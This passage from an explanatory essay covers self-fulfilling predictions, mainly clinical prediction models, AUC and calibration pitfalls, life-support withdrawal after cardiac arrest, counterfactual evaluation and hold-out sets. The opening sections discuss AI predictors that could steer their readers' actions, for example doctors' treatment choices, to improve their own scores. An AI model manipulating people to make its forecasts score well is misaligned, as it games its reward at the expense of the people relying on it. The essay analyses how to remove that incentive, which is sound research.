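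The theory assumes that all the predictors have the same information, and the experiment used an artificial environment. The incentive to be honest is weaker for actions that nobody takes, because those forecasts can't be checked against an outcome. The list of actions also has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish, so the AI can still influence what the professor orders.

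Boeken and colleagues later proved that classical scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts, even when a forecast affects the outcome only through which of the listed actions is chosen. They suggest either estimating the forecast's error directly or scoring the predictor on how well the decision turns out for the person making it, plus a suitably scaled accuracy score. The second option requires developers to specify what that person values, which Hudson's method avoids.

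Forecasts for each action suit the hospital better than the start-up. Doctors can compare the risks with and without treatment, regardless of any forecast others have announced. The founder could ask for her chance of success if she hires more staff, but that chance still depends on how much her investors provide after reading the forecast. Unless the question also specifies what the investors do, the AI must still choose among several self-consistent answers.

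## Does the choice of target prevent self-fulfilling predictions?

Predictions can be self-fulfilling in two ways that are easy to confuse. Developers may reward a predictor for matching outcomes that its answers influence, which gives it an incentive to choose answers that will come true. Even without that incentive, a prediction can come true because of what people do after reading it. Developers can remove the incentive by changing the scoring, but readers would still react to the prediction as they would to the same number in a printed table.

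Fybish and Susnjak describe two kinds of hospital model that show how much the outcome depends on how staff respond to a prediction. One predicts that a patient is likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, so staff arrange extra follow-up and the patient stays at home. The other predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care and the patient dies. These effects don't require either model to have an incentive to influence anyone. The predicted outcome occurs only in the second case because staff gave more care to the patient who might return and less to the patient who might die.

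### Which targets remove the incentive

Whether a predictor has an incentive to influence people depends on which outcomes developers use to score it, so choosing a target does not settle the question. Fitting a model of untreated or usual-care risk to old records gives it no reward for influencing anyone, and a counterfactual oracle has no such reward either.

The risk once a prediction is used depends by definition on the prediction, so an AI scored against real outcomes can improve its score by steering them. Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, which is meant to let an AI estimate the same risk without being rewarded for steering outcomes.

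Even a predictor of untreated risk can have an incentive to influence treatment if developers score it on current patients. Suppose they score it only on patients whom doctors leave untreated after reading its forecasts. The predictor could then improve its average score by giving forecasts that lead doctors to treat the patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. Othman and Sandholm found the same problem with forecasts for several possible actions.

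Removing the incentive stops training from favouring predictors that exploit their readers. It does nothing about the effect of an honest answer.

### Announcing each target to the same doctors

The 100 patients show how large that effect can be. Their risk of death is 40% without treatment, 20% with treatment and 27% under usual care. Under rule A, doctors treat more patients as the announced risk rises. Under rule B, they treat everyone if the announced risk is at most 30% and nobody if it is higher. Under both rules, they no longer consider which patients have worsened.

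| Target | Number announced | Treated under A | Observed risk under A | Treated under B | Observed risk under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | 40% | 80 | 24% | 0 | 40% |
| Usual-care risk | 27% | 54 | 29.2% | 100 | 20% |
| Risk in use | 28.6% under A; 20% or 40% under B | 57 | 28.6% | 100 or 0 | 20% or 40% |

Under rule B, announcing the untreated risk gives the worst result in the table. Doctors hear 40%, treat nobody, and 40 patients die, compared with 27 before the forecast existed. The forecast is still perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes after the hospital introduced it would find no error.

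The same announcement gives the best result under rule A. Doctors treat 80 patients and 24 die, three fewer than under usual care, although the forecast looks 16 points too high. Announcing the usual-care risk instead leads doctors to treat 54 patients, four more than before, but about two more die because doctors no longer concentrate on the patients who have worsened.

If doctors ignore who has worsened, whether an announced risk comes true depends only on how many patients they treat. The untreated risk of 40% comes true only if they treat nobody, the treated risk of 20% only if they treat everyone, and the usual-care risk of 27% if they treat 65 of the 100. The risk once the prediction is used always comes true if the forecaster has predicted the doctors' response correctly, so choosing this target cannot prevent self-fulfilment.

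A prediction that does not fulfil itself can still harm patients. Suppose the doctors in rule B lowered their threshold from 30% to 25%. If the forecast were 27%, they would then treat nobody, and 40 patients would die, 13 more than under usual care. The forecast would not have fulfilled itself, because it would be 13 points too low.

### Models that harm patients and still rank them well

Hospitals usually judge a model by its accuracy, and van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) worked out when a harmful model can still pass that test. Their main example develops the earlier radiotherapy case. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, although those tumours respond better to radiation. A medical centre has been treating everyone, and experts advise it to treat fewer patients because of the side effects. The centre decides to treat only the patients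 with the longest predicted survival.

The centre therefore stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours and treats only those with slow-growing tumours. In the formal version of the example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

Suppose 50 patients have slow-growing tumours and 50 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 50% survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

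| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.55 |
| After the model, only slow-growing treated | 25 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.66 |

Ten more patients die within six months, and the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, rises. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than the others, and withdrawing their treatment widened the gap in outcomes.

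Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. A harmful model can also be self-fulfilling in their technical sense, with an AUC that stays the same or rises. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would therefore think the model was a success.

The proofs apply to a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. The old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only the group whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. The new policy therefore changes treatment for exactly one group, and the AUC rises if that change moves the groups' outcomes further apart.

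In this setting, the change in AUC depends on the direction of the treatment's effect. If treatment does not make the predicted event less likely in either group, the model is self-fulfilling. If treatment makes the event less likely in both groups, the AUC falls. For a treatment that helps both groups, this leaves four cases.

| Event predicted and who gets treatment | Old policy | AUC after introduction | Effect on patients |
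|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat those with good prospects | Treat everyone | Rises | Harmful |
| Survival; treat those with good prospects | Treat no one | Rises | Beneficial |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Falls | Harmful |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Falls | Beneficial |

When a treatment helps both groups, the change in the AUC does not indicate whether using the model causes harm. That depends on the old policy, which determines whether the model takes a useful treatment away from one group or gives it to one. The full analysis also covers treatments that harm some patients. In those cases, the change in the AUC helps identify harm, but only when considered together with the old policy and whether the predicted event is good or bad.

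These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy in the old records. A model that ranked past patients very well can still harm future patients, even if researchers have confirmed its accuracy at other hospitals.

A model's AUC can fall because its use is helping patients. Suppose doctors use a model to identify people at high risk of a heart attack and begin giving them a preventive drug that nobody took before. The high-risk group then has fewer heart attacks and becomes harder to distinguish from everyone else, so the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would be ending a successful programme. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that American and European drug regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI appear to concentrate on predictive performance, which cannot show whether the AUC fell because treatment worked or because the model got worse.

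Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions. They calculated outcomes for a grid of 4,840 combinations of assumptions, leaving out those in which the feature had made no difference to past outcomes. The feature was present in 20% or 50% of patients. It multiplied the odds of the event by 1.1 to 2.5, and treatment multiplied them by 0.4 to 2.5. The treatment's effect could also differ between patients with and without the feature.

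Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. They also appeared when the researchers kept only treatments that help on average, which regulators usually require before approving a drug. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. The calculations used no patient data, so they show that such models can arise under ordinary assumptions but not how common they are in hospitals.

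Some doctors respond to poor forecasts by treating less. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor expected outcome. This use follows the same logic as rule B. Whether it harms patients depends on whether the treatment would be futile for them, and an accurate survival forecast does not establish that.

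### Why staying calibrated can mean changing nothing

Calibration might seem a safer check than the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it has changed no group's risk. For a group with feature x, the change in risk is

$$\bigl[\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\bigr]\,\bigl[P(Y^{a=1}=1\mid x)-P(Y^{a=0}=1\mid x)\bigr].$$

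The first bracket is the change in treatment, and the second is the treatment's effect. If the forecast matches the group's risk both before and after doctors start using it, the risk has not changed, so one of the brackets must be zero. This means that either doctors treat the group as before, or the treatment does not change its risk. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

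This result does not contradict the 40% forecast under rule B, which was calibrated only after its introduction. Usual care had produced 27 deaths, so the forecast was 13 points too high for the old records. Perfect calibration after introduction is reassuring only if the forecast also fitted the outcomes before, and in that case the model has not improved outcomes either.

The conclusion needs qualifying when the old policy treated only some patients in a group. Suppose the invented hospital announces a risk of 27%, and its doctors respond by treating 65 patients at random instead of the 50 they used to choose by watching who worsened. Deaths stay at 27, so the forecast is calibrated before and after. But 15 more patients are treated, about two more of those who worsened die, and about two fewer of the stable patients die. The model has changed who dies without changing how many, which cannot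 happen in the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study. They leave past policies that vary between patients, and features with more than two values, to future work.

### Forecasts that end life support

When a patient remains in a coma after cardiac arrest, doctors forecast whether the brain will recover. A forecast of poor recovery can lead them and the family to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the brain would have recovered. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* calls withdrawal the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, occurring in 40% to 80% of comatose survivors. The pattern extends to other severe brain injuries. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining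 treatment, and doctors are much more likely to limit treatment when they expect a patient to die.

Researchers cannot randomly assign patients to have life support withdrawn, so they have to estimate what would have happened if it had continued. One way is to look at similar patients who stayed on life support. May, Ruthazer and colleagues did this in *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (2019). All of the patients whose life support ended early died, while 21% of the matched patients had a good outcome. The researchers predicted that 19% of those whose life support ended early would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued.

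Under European guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours before making the forecast. The guidelines list signs of a poor outcome, such as absent eye reflexes, certain brain-wave patterns and high blood levels of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. Two or more of these signs indicate that a poor outcome is likely. With fewer, the prognosis is uncertain, and the guidelines suggest that doctors keep observing the patient and reassess.

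Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, tested how safe withdrawal is after that point. They studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest, typically on about the sixth day. They matched these patients with others from hospitals in South Korea and Italy where withdrawal is rare or does not happen. Matched patients had the same number of poor signs and a similar estimated chance of withdrawal, based on facts such as age and the time until the heart restarted. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities at six months.

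| Patients compared | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome in matched patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more poor signs, matched in South Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more poor signs, matched in Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number of signs, matched in South Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Any number of signs, matched in Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

For patients with two or more poor signs, Lagebrant and colleagues found a negligible risk that withdrawing treatment had made a wrong prediction come true. Continuing treatment would also have left some of these patients alive with severe disability, as happened to 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones.

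The losses were among patients whose prognosis was uncertain. The researchers reweighted all the Korean and Italian patients to resemble those whose life support had ended, and estimated that 17% to 18% of the latter would have had a good outcome. The paper's summary applies this figure to patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the denominator is everyone whose life support ended. The rate among patients with an uncertain prognosis must be higher, because nobody with two or more poor signs did well. In the matched South Korean group, all 55 good outcomes were among the 148 patients with fewer than two recorded poor signs, a rate of 37%. In the matched Italian group, the rate was 43 of 94, or 46%.

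These percentages could be too high. The researchers found matches for only 60% of the patients in South Korea and 33% in Italy, and very few for those most likely to have life support withdrawn. Doctors may also have seen reasons for pessimism that the data did not record. When Lagebrant and colleagues compared all eligible patients, including those who kept their life support, the rate of good outcomes was 31% to 32% in both kinds of hospital. The estimate could still be right, because 88 lost recoveries among 2,768 patients would lower the overall rate by only about three points, which other differences in care could hide. But we would also expect similar rates if doctors had mostly chosen patients who were not going to recover.

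A second approach is to ask experts. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. They asked 38 specialists to review the 1,431 whose potential for recovery was unknown because they had died after life support was withdrawn, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts at a time saw each patient's history, scans and brain-wave recordings, and each estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

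| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | Every expert thought it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 64% is the share of patients for whom at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, not the share who would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%. The 64% also includes some of the 564 patients who died of organ failure or another arrest. Elmer and colleagues kept them in because doctors may have held back treatments such as dialysis after judging the outlook poor.

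The experts' estimates are much more pessimistic than Lagebrant and colleagues' results. This may be partly because the studies covered different patients, since many in the American group died within three days and some were dying of causes other than brain injury. The experts may also be too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where doctors often end treatment because of a poor prognosis. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes. The experts recognised that these patients had good prospects, but that does not show that they can judge the patients who died.

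In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest and did not have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 (33%) had a good outcome. A single poor sign could be misleading, since 5 of the 29 patients with a good outcome who were tested in the first week lacked normal eye reflexes. But no patient with a good outcome had two or more poor signs within 14 days.

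The rule was tested on at most 33 recoveries, so it could have an error rate of about 9% and still make no errors by chance. The study also left out 39 patients whose life support ended in the first four weeks, the people a self-fulfilling forecast would affect. Their test results resembled those of patients who did badly, so it is less likely, though still possible, that the study missed many recoveries. The doctors and families of the 101 patients also knew the test results, which may have influenced later care.

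These deaths also affect how doctors learn. Elmer and colleagues point out that each death after withdrawal appears to confirm the pessimistic forecast that led to it. A doctor who learns from such cases is like an AI trained on outcomes that its own answers influenced. Both can become too pessimistic without trying to make their forecasts come true.

### How much depends on the target and how much on the rule

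A better target can break that cycle when doctors stop treatment because of a misleading forecast. Suppose 30% of a group of comatose patients would recover if life support continued, and doctors withdraw it from half of them, chosen without regard to their prospects. The records show 15% recovering, which is the correct figure under usual care. If doctors withdraw life support whenever the forecast is below 20%, a model fitted to those records will predict 15%, so they will withdraw it from everyone and nobody will recover. A model of recovery with continued life support would predict 30%, so doctors would continue treatment.

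The same model could not help a group whose chance with continued treatment was 10%, because doctors would stop treatment even if they were given the correct number. Whether that is wrong depends on how small a chance the patients would have wanted to pursue, which can't be settled by choosing a different prediction target. Elmer and colleagues note that families can reasonably choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, because of the burden of treatment or the quality of life that might follow.

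The cardiac arrest studies mostly suggest that self-fulfilling predictions come from the rule for acting on a forecast. The signs were the same whether doctors stopped treatment or waited, and in Lagebrant and colleagues' data the apparent losses came from stopping when the signs left the prognosis uncertain. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients with an uncertain prognosis, even though those patients had not been predicted to do badly.

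Rules that delay the withdrawal of life support are not enough on their own. Lagebrant and colleagues found that patients whose life support ended after the median of 143 hours had a better chance of a good outcome with continued life support than those whose life support ended between 72 and 143 hours. Good outcomes occurred in 23% to 30% of the patients matched to the later group and 10% to 15% of those matched to the earlier one. Fewer patients in the later group had two signs of a poor prognosis, so doctors had acted on weaker evidence despite waiting longer. Hospitals can test changes to such rules even though they cannot randomise withdrawal itself. *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest* (Scales, Golan and colleagues, 2016) used a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of hospitals adopt a new practice at different, randomly assigned times.

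The radiotherapy example depends more on the target. The centre wanted to spare patients side effects that were not worth enduring, and it used expected survival to judge who would benefit. Forecasts with and without radiotherapy would have shown a 50% chance of survival either way for patients with slow-growing tumours, but 40% with treatment and 20% without it for those with fast-growing tumours. Doctors with the same aim would then have treated the patients with fast-growing tumours instead.

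Rule B is harder to correct with a better forecast if doctors deliberately reserve a scarce treatment for patients with good prospects. Suppose the invented hospital has only 50 courses of treatment and can wait to see who worsens. Its doctors know from accurate forecasts that treatment lowers the risk of death from 60% to 30% for patients who worsen and from 20% to 10% for those who stay stable. If they treat the stable patients because their prospects are better, 35 of the 100 patients die. If they treat the patients who benefit most, 25 die. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the ten extra deaths result from the rule.

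## What each target leaves impossible to check

A hospital can check a forecast directly only against outcomes under the treatment policy the forecast assumes. For the 100 patients, records from before the model show 27 deaths under usual care, and later records show the deaths that followed the forecast's announcement. Neither set can show that 40 would have died without treatment. Researchers can learn more by withholding the forecast from randomly chosen patients, which measures the effect of using the forecast, or by randomising the treatment itself, which measures the effect of treatment.

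### Checking the risk without treatment

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of the 100 patients would die without treatment. An auditor who checks this against the outcomes of all 100 patients finds 27 deaths and wrongly concludes that the model is 13 points too high. Checking only the 50 patients whom doctors left untreated leads to nearly the same error, because 28% of them died.

Auditors can correct the comparison with the same method developers use to estimate the risk, which is to give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Few have tried this. Keogh and van Geloven cite a 2021 review that found 13 studies of prediction under interventions, none of which assessed how well the predictions performed.

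Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out three methods. One of them weights the squared error of each untreated patient:

$$\psi(0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{I(A=0)}{P(A=0\mid X)}\,(Y-\hat\mu)^2\right].$$

Here $I(A=0)$ is 1 for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones, X contains everything needed to account for doctors' treatment choices, and $\hat\mu$ is the model's prediction. Another method uses the untreated patients to estimate how large the error tends to be for each kind of patient, then averages over everyone, including the treated. A "doubly robust" method combines the two and works if either the model of treatment or the model of errors is correct. All three can give a valid result even when the prediction model is wrong, so a hospital could use them to test an old score that was not designed to predict untreated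 risk.

Comparing predictions with observed outcomes can favor the model that is worse at predicting outcomes without treatment. In one of Boyer and colleagues' simulations, about half the people received treatment. Measured against observed outcomes, a model that ignored treatment had an average squared error of 2.9, while a model designed to predict outcomes without treatment had an error of 5.5. Their true errors for outcomes without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0, respectively, and the weighted check recovered both.

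They then applied the methods to the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke without statins. Their data came from 4,149 participants in an American study who had no cardiovascular disease and had never taken a statin. They developed two models on half of these people and tested both models on the other half.

| How they measured average squared error | Ordinary model | Model of risk without statins |
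|---|---|---|
| Against observed outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Modelling the error | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

Both models appear to perform worse when assessed for a population without statins, where the ordinary model generally underestimated risk. Under the corrected methods, the model built to predict risk without statins performs slightly better than the ordinary one. But the three methods should agree, apart from chance, if the models they rely on are right. Boyer and colleagues interpret the spread from 0.086 to 0.109 as a sign that at least one of these underlying models may be wrong. The ranking results are also confusing, because they write that the AUC was lower without statins but report higher values, 0.72 to 0.78 instead of 0.71.

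These checks can miss errors caused by gaps in the records, because they rely on the same records as the models they test. If the invented hospital had never recorded which patients worsened, its developers would wrongly estimate an untreated risk of 28%, and an auditor using the same records would find that estimate perfectly calibrated.

Keogh and van Geloven extended the approach to treatment that may start at any time, again by censoring patients who depart from the treatment plan and reweighting the rest. In their simulations, this recovered the true performance when the assumptions held. When they broke the assumptions, the results were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than results from using only the patients who happened to follow the plan.

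The real-data example used 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

| | No transplant | Transplant now |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

The "observed" events are estimates, since weighting reconstructs what would have happened if everyone had followed the plan. Both average predictions were within one percentage point of these estimates. The c-index is the chance that, of two patients, the one whose event came sooner had the higher predicted risk, and guessing would give 0.5. By this measure, the model ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant but hardly at all by their risk with one, and a team allocating livers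 would want to know both.

### When everyone at high risk gets treatment

A hospital that strictly follows its model can't check untreated risk in patients above the treatment threshold, because all of them are treated. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of death without treatment, and the hospital's rule is to treat anyone above 25%. If doctors leave 50 of them untreated at random, the death rate among those 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 10 exceptions, the standard error is about 15 points. With no exceptions, positivity fails, and there are no untreated patients to reweight.

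The hospital can still check the model on patients below the threshold, but a model that is accurate for patients at 5% risk may be inaccurate for patients at 40%. Keogh and van Geloven advise testing only treatment plans that enough people in the data followed. This avoids unreliable estimates but leaves the forecasts that trigger treatment unchecked.

A trial that randomised treatment would include untreated patients at every level of risk. If it assigned 500 patients like the 100 in the invented example to each option, and they all kept to it, about 40% would die without treatment and 20% with it, each with a standard error of about 2 points. The trial would still check only average risks in a group, because no patient experiences both options. It would also lack the patients whom doctors refuse to leave untreated, such as asthmatics with pneumonia.

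Some errors can be found without outcome data. Sperrin and colleagues require that the risk a model predicts if a patient starts a drug today match the risk it predicts shortly after the patient has started, if nothing else has changed. The model that counted a drug's benefit twice fails this test. A model can pass even if its assumed drug effect is wrong, because the test checks only whether its predictions agree with one another.

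### Usual-care risk after the model arrives

Before deployment, developers can check usual-care risk by counting outcomes if someone keeps following patients after treatment starts. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that some registries stop following dialysis patients at transplantation. Developers can use such a registry to test a forecast of death before any transplant, but not a forecast of death under usual care.

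Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write f(x) for the risk of patients with characteristics x under usual care, when doctors have no score, and g(x) for their risk when doctors use one. Once every doctor has the score, hospitals observe only g, and they cannot work out f from it.

Suppose 20 of the 100 patients die in the year after deployment. That count alone doesn't show whether the score helped, because f may have changed. If nothing else has changed, f is still 27% and using the score prevented seven deaths. If a better drug arrived that year, f might have fallen to 22%, so using the score prevented two. If the drug was better still, f might be 15%, and using the score caused five extra deaths.

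Recording treatments is of limited help, because the notes rarely show whether a surgeon who operated after reading a high score would have operated without it. Developers also can't use the patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors decided whom to treat partly by the scores.

A hold-out set solves this by keeping a group of patients in whom f can still be estimated. The hospital chooses these patients at random and withholds their scores. Their doctors judge the risk themselves and can offer any treatment available to other patients. Developers then use this group's outcomes to check or refit the usual-care forecast.

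With 500 patients held out and a risk near 27%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27\times 0.73}{500}}\approx 0.02,$$

or 2 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from about 23% to 31%. That would easily distinguish 27% from 20%, but reducing the standard error to half a point would take almost 8,000 patients. Checking calibration across the range of predictions is harder still. If the hospital divided the 500 into ten groups by risk, a group with a risk of 27% would have a standard error of about 6 points.

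If using the score lowers deaths from 27% to 20%, withholding it from a hold-out set of 500 patients would also lead to about 35 deaths that the score would have prevented.

### How many patients to hold out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size by weighing those losses against the benefit of a better score for everyone else. With N patients in total and n held out, the expected cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1\,n+k_2(n)\,(N-n).$$

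Here $k_1$ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a patient whose score developers fitted to n held-out patients. Cost could mean deaths, cases of disease or money. As n grows, $k_2(n)$ falls, but more slowly each time. The best size is reached when

$$k_1-k_2(n)=-(N-n)\,k_2'(n),$$

which means that the loss to one more held-out patient equals the gain to all the others from that patient's data.

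One example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The calculation used about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, with treatment for the 10% of women at highest predicted risk. The best hold-out set had 10,271 women, under 3% of the total, and led to 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia across all the pregnancies. A method with fewer assumptions gave a set of 13,313 women and 8,164 expected cases, so the exact size had little effect on the number of cases. Making the set too large is usually a smaller mistake than making it too small, because a score fitted to very few patients can be very inaccurate.

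These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers had no access to the score's original data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with n. They also say aspirin lowers a woman's risk to 63% of its untreated level, but their formula multiplies the risk by 0.37, which exaggerates the benefit.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove a more general result about the shortfall compared with using a perfect estimate of f. If risks drift over time and a score is never updated, or is refitted to patients whose doctors used it, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to the population size, $N$. With well-chosen hold-out sets, it grows only as $N^{2/3}$, so a population 1,000 times larger has 100 times the shortfall. The proof assumes that a score helps patients more the closer it is to the usual-care risk. That may hold for aspirin in pregnancy, but the pneumonia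 and radiotherapy examples show that an accurate usual-care forecast can lead doctors to withhold treatment from patients who need it. A hold-out set would keep such a forecast accurate but would not prevent that harm.

### Who can go without a forecast

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two models. SPARRA predicts a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. The health service updates the scores monthly, and family doctors can use them alongside much else they know about the patient. The researchers think that withholding scores for a hold-out set of patients could be defensible because any harm would probably be small and slow. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. The researchers consider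 a hold-out set there a gross violation of research ethics, because a missed alert could delay life-saving treatment and the patients may be too ill to give meaningful consent.

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices better, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model refitted to them could be wrong for everyone else. Randomly choosing whole hospitals or areas gives neighbours the same care, but care then differs between places, and the sample is less representative if few areas take part.

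In an ordinary drug trial, researchers can justify randomisation because they don't know which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues observe that this justification applies to a prediction model only when it is new. If the model has proved helpful, patients treated without it can expect worse care, and if it has not proved helpful, there is little reason to use it. This favours randomising at launch, when the comparison would also show whether the model works. The argument also weakens the objection to testing a sepsis model, at least before anyone knows that its alerts help.

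The model may still affect held-out patients. Doctors who have seen thousands of scores learn which patients the model scores as high-risk, and they may apply that knowledge when no score is shown. Suppose this lowers the death rate in the hold-out set from 27% to 24%, while 20% of the other patients die. The model then appears to save four lives per 100 patients instead of seven. The 24% is accurate for current care without a displayed score, but it underestimates the death rate under doctors who never had the model.

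Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues regard lasting changes of this kind as ordinary drift in practice, which is reasonable when the aim is to refit the score. The score's influence on the care of held-out patients matters more when the aim is to measure the model's benefit. Assigning separate doctors to those patients would reduce this influence, provided the doctors had not used the score or learned from colleagues who had.

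### Risk in use and the numbers nobody announced

The risk in use cannot be observed before deployment because nobody has yet read the forecast. After deployment, a hospital can compare the number it announced with the outcomes, but it cannot directly observe what would have happened if it had announced a different number. Under rule B, for example, a hospital that announces 40% cannot tell from its records that a forecast of 20% would also have come true.

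Developers cannot tell from the observed match how strongly doctors react to the forecast. Under rule A, the forecast of 28.6% comes true because doctors respond to it by treating 57 patients, but it would also come true if they treated 57 randomly chosen patients whatever the forecast. Developers need to distinguish these cases to know whether changing the forecast would change the number of deaths.

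They could give doctors different numbers for randomly chosen groups of patients. Suppose doctors hear 25% for 500 patients and 32% for another 500. Under rule A, the death rates would be 30% and 27.2%, a difference of 2.8 points with a standard error of almost 3 points, so the experiment would probably miss the effect. The doctors of at least one group would also receive a number that the hospital did not believe, and doctors who discovered this might trust the next forecast less.

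Reporting a range leaves more that can't be observed. Heitzig wants every way of narrowing a reported set to lead to a probability inside that set. A set of ten values has 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one, and a reader acts on only one of them. The outcome may contradict the claim about that subset, but the claims about the other 1,023 depend on the AI's model of its readers.

A match between forecast and outcome also doesn't show that the forecast did any good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model may stay calibrated because using it changed nothing. To measure benefit, researchers need a trial of the model itself, such as a cluster randomised trial. For the invented hospital, such a trial might find death rates of 27% without the forecast and 20% with it. A trial of the treatment would find 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Neither trial can replace the other, because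 the group without forecasts in the model's trial still gets usual care.

Trials of prediction models are rare. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) reports that publications on clinical prediction models have risen almost fourfold in three decades, but only a small fraction evaluate the effect on patients. Trials can be slow and expensive, and developers may update the model before one ends. A disappointing result is also hard to interpret because the forecasts may have been wrong, doctors may have ignored them, or the treatment may not have worked.

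### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Although weighting fails under a strict treatment threshold, researchers can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores fall just above the threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 25%, a patient with a predicted risk of 25.1% gets treatment and one with 24.9% does not, but the two should be similar, including in ways that nobody measured.

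With R for the score and c for the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

$$\tau=\lim_{r\downarrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r]-\lim_{r\uparrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r].$$

If 25% of patients just below the treatment threshold die and 12.5% of those just above it do, treatment lowers the risk near the threshold by 12.5 percentage points. The 25% also estimates how many patients just above the threshold would have died without treatment, but it can't be used to estimate this for patients with a predicted risk of 60%.

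When doctors don't always follow the threshold, researchers divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in the share treated. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) illustrates this with research on whether the contrast dye used in scans damages the kidneys. The research covered 156,028 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, for whom guidelines recommended a scan with the dye when a blood test exceeded a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about ten years older on average than those below, but the difference was much smaller near the cutoff.

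Crossing the cutoff changed a standard measure of long-term kidney function by −0.1 units, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.1. For patients who had the scan because they crossed the cutoff, the estimate was −0.4, with an interval from −4.9 to 4.0. The study therefore found no evidence of harm near the cutoff but could not rule it out, and it could not determine whether there was harm for patients with test results far from the cutoff.

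Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking whether patients' earlier characteristics, or the number of patients, jump at the threshold. A jump may mean that doctors adjusted scores to get the treatment they preferred, but finding no jump does not prove that the groups on either side of the threshold are comparable.

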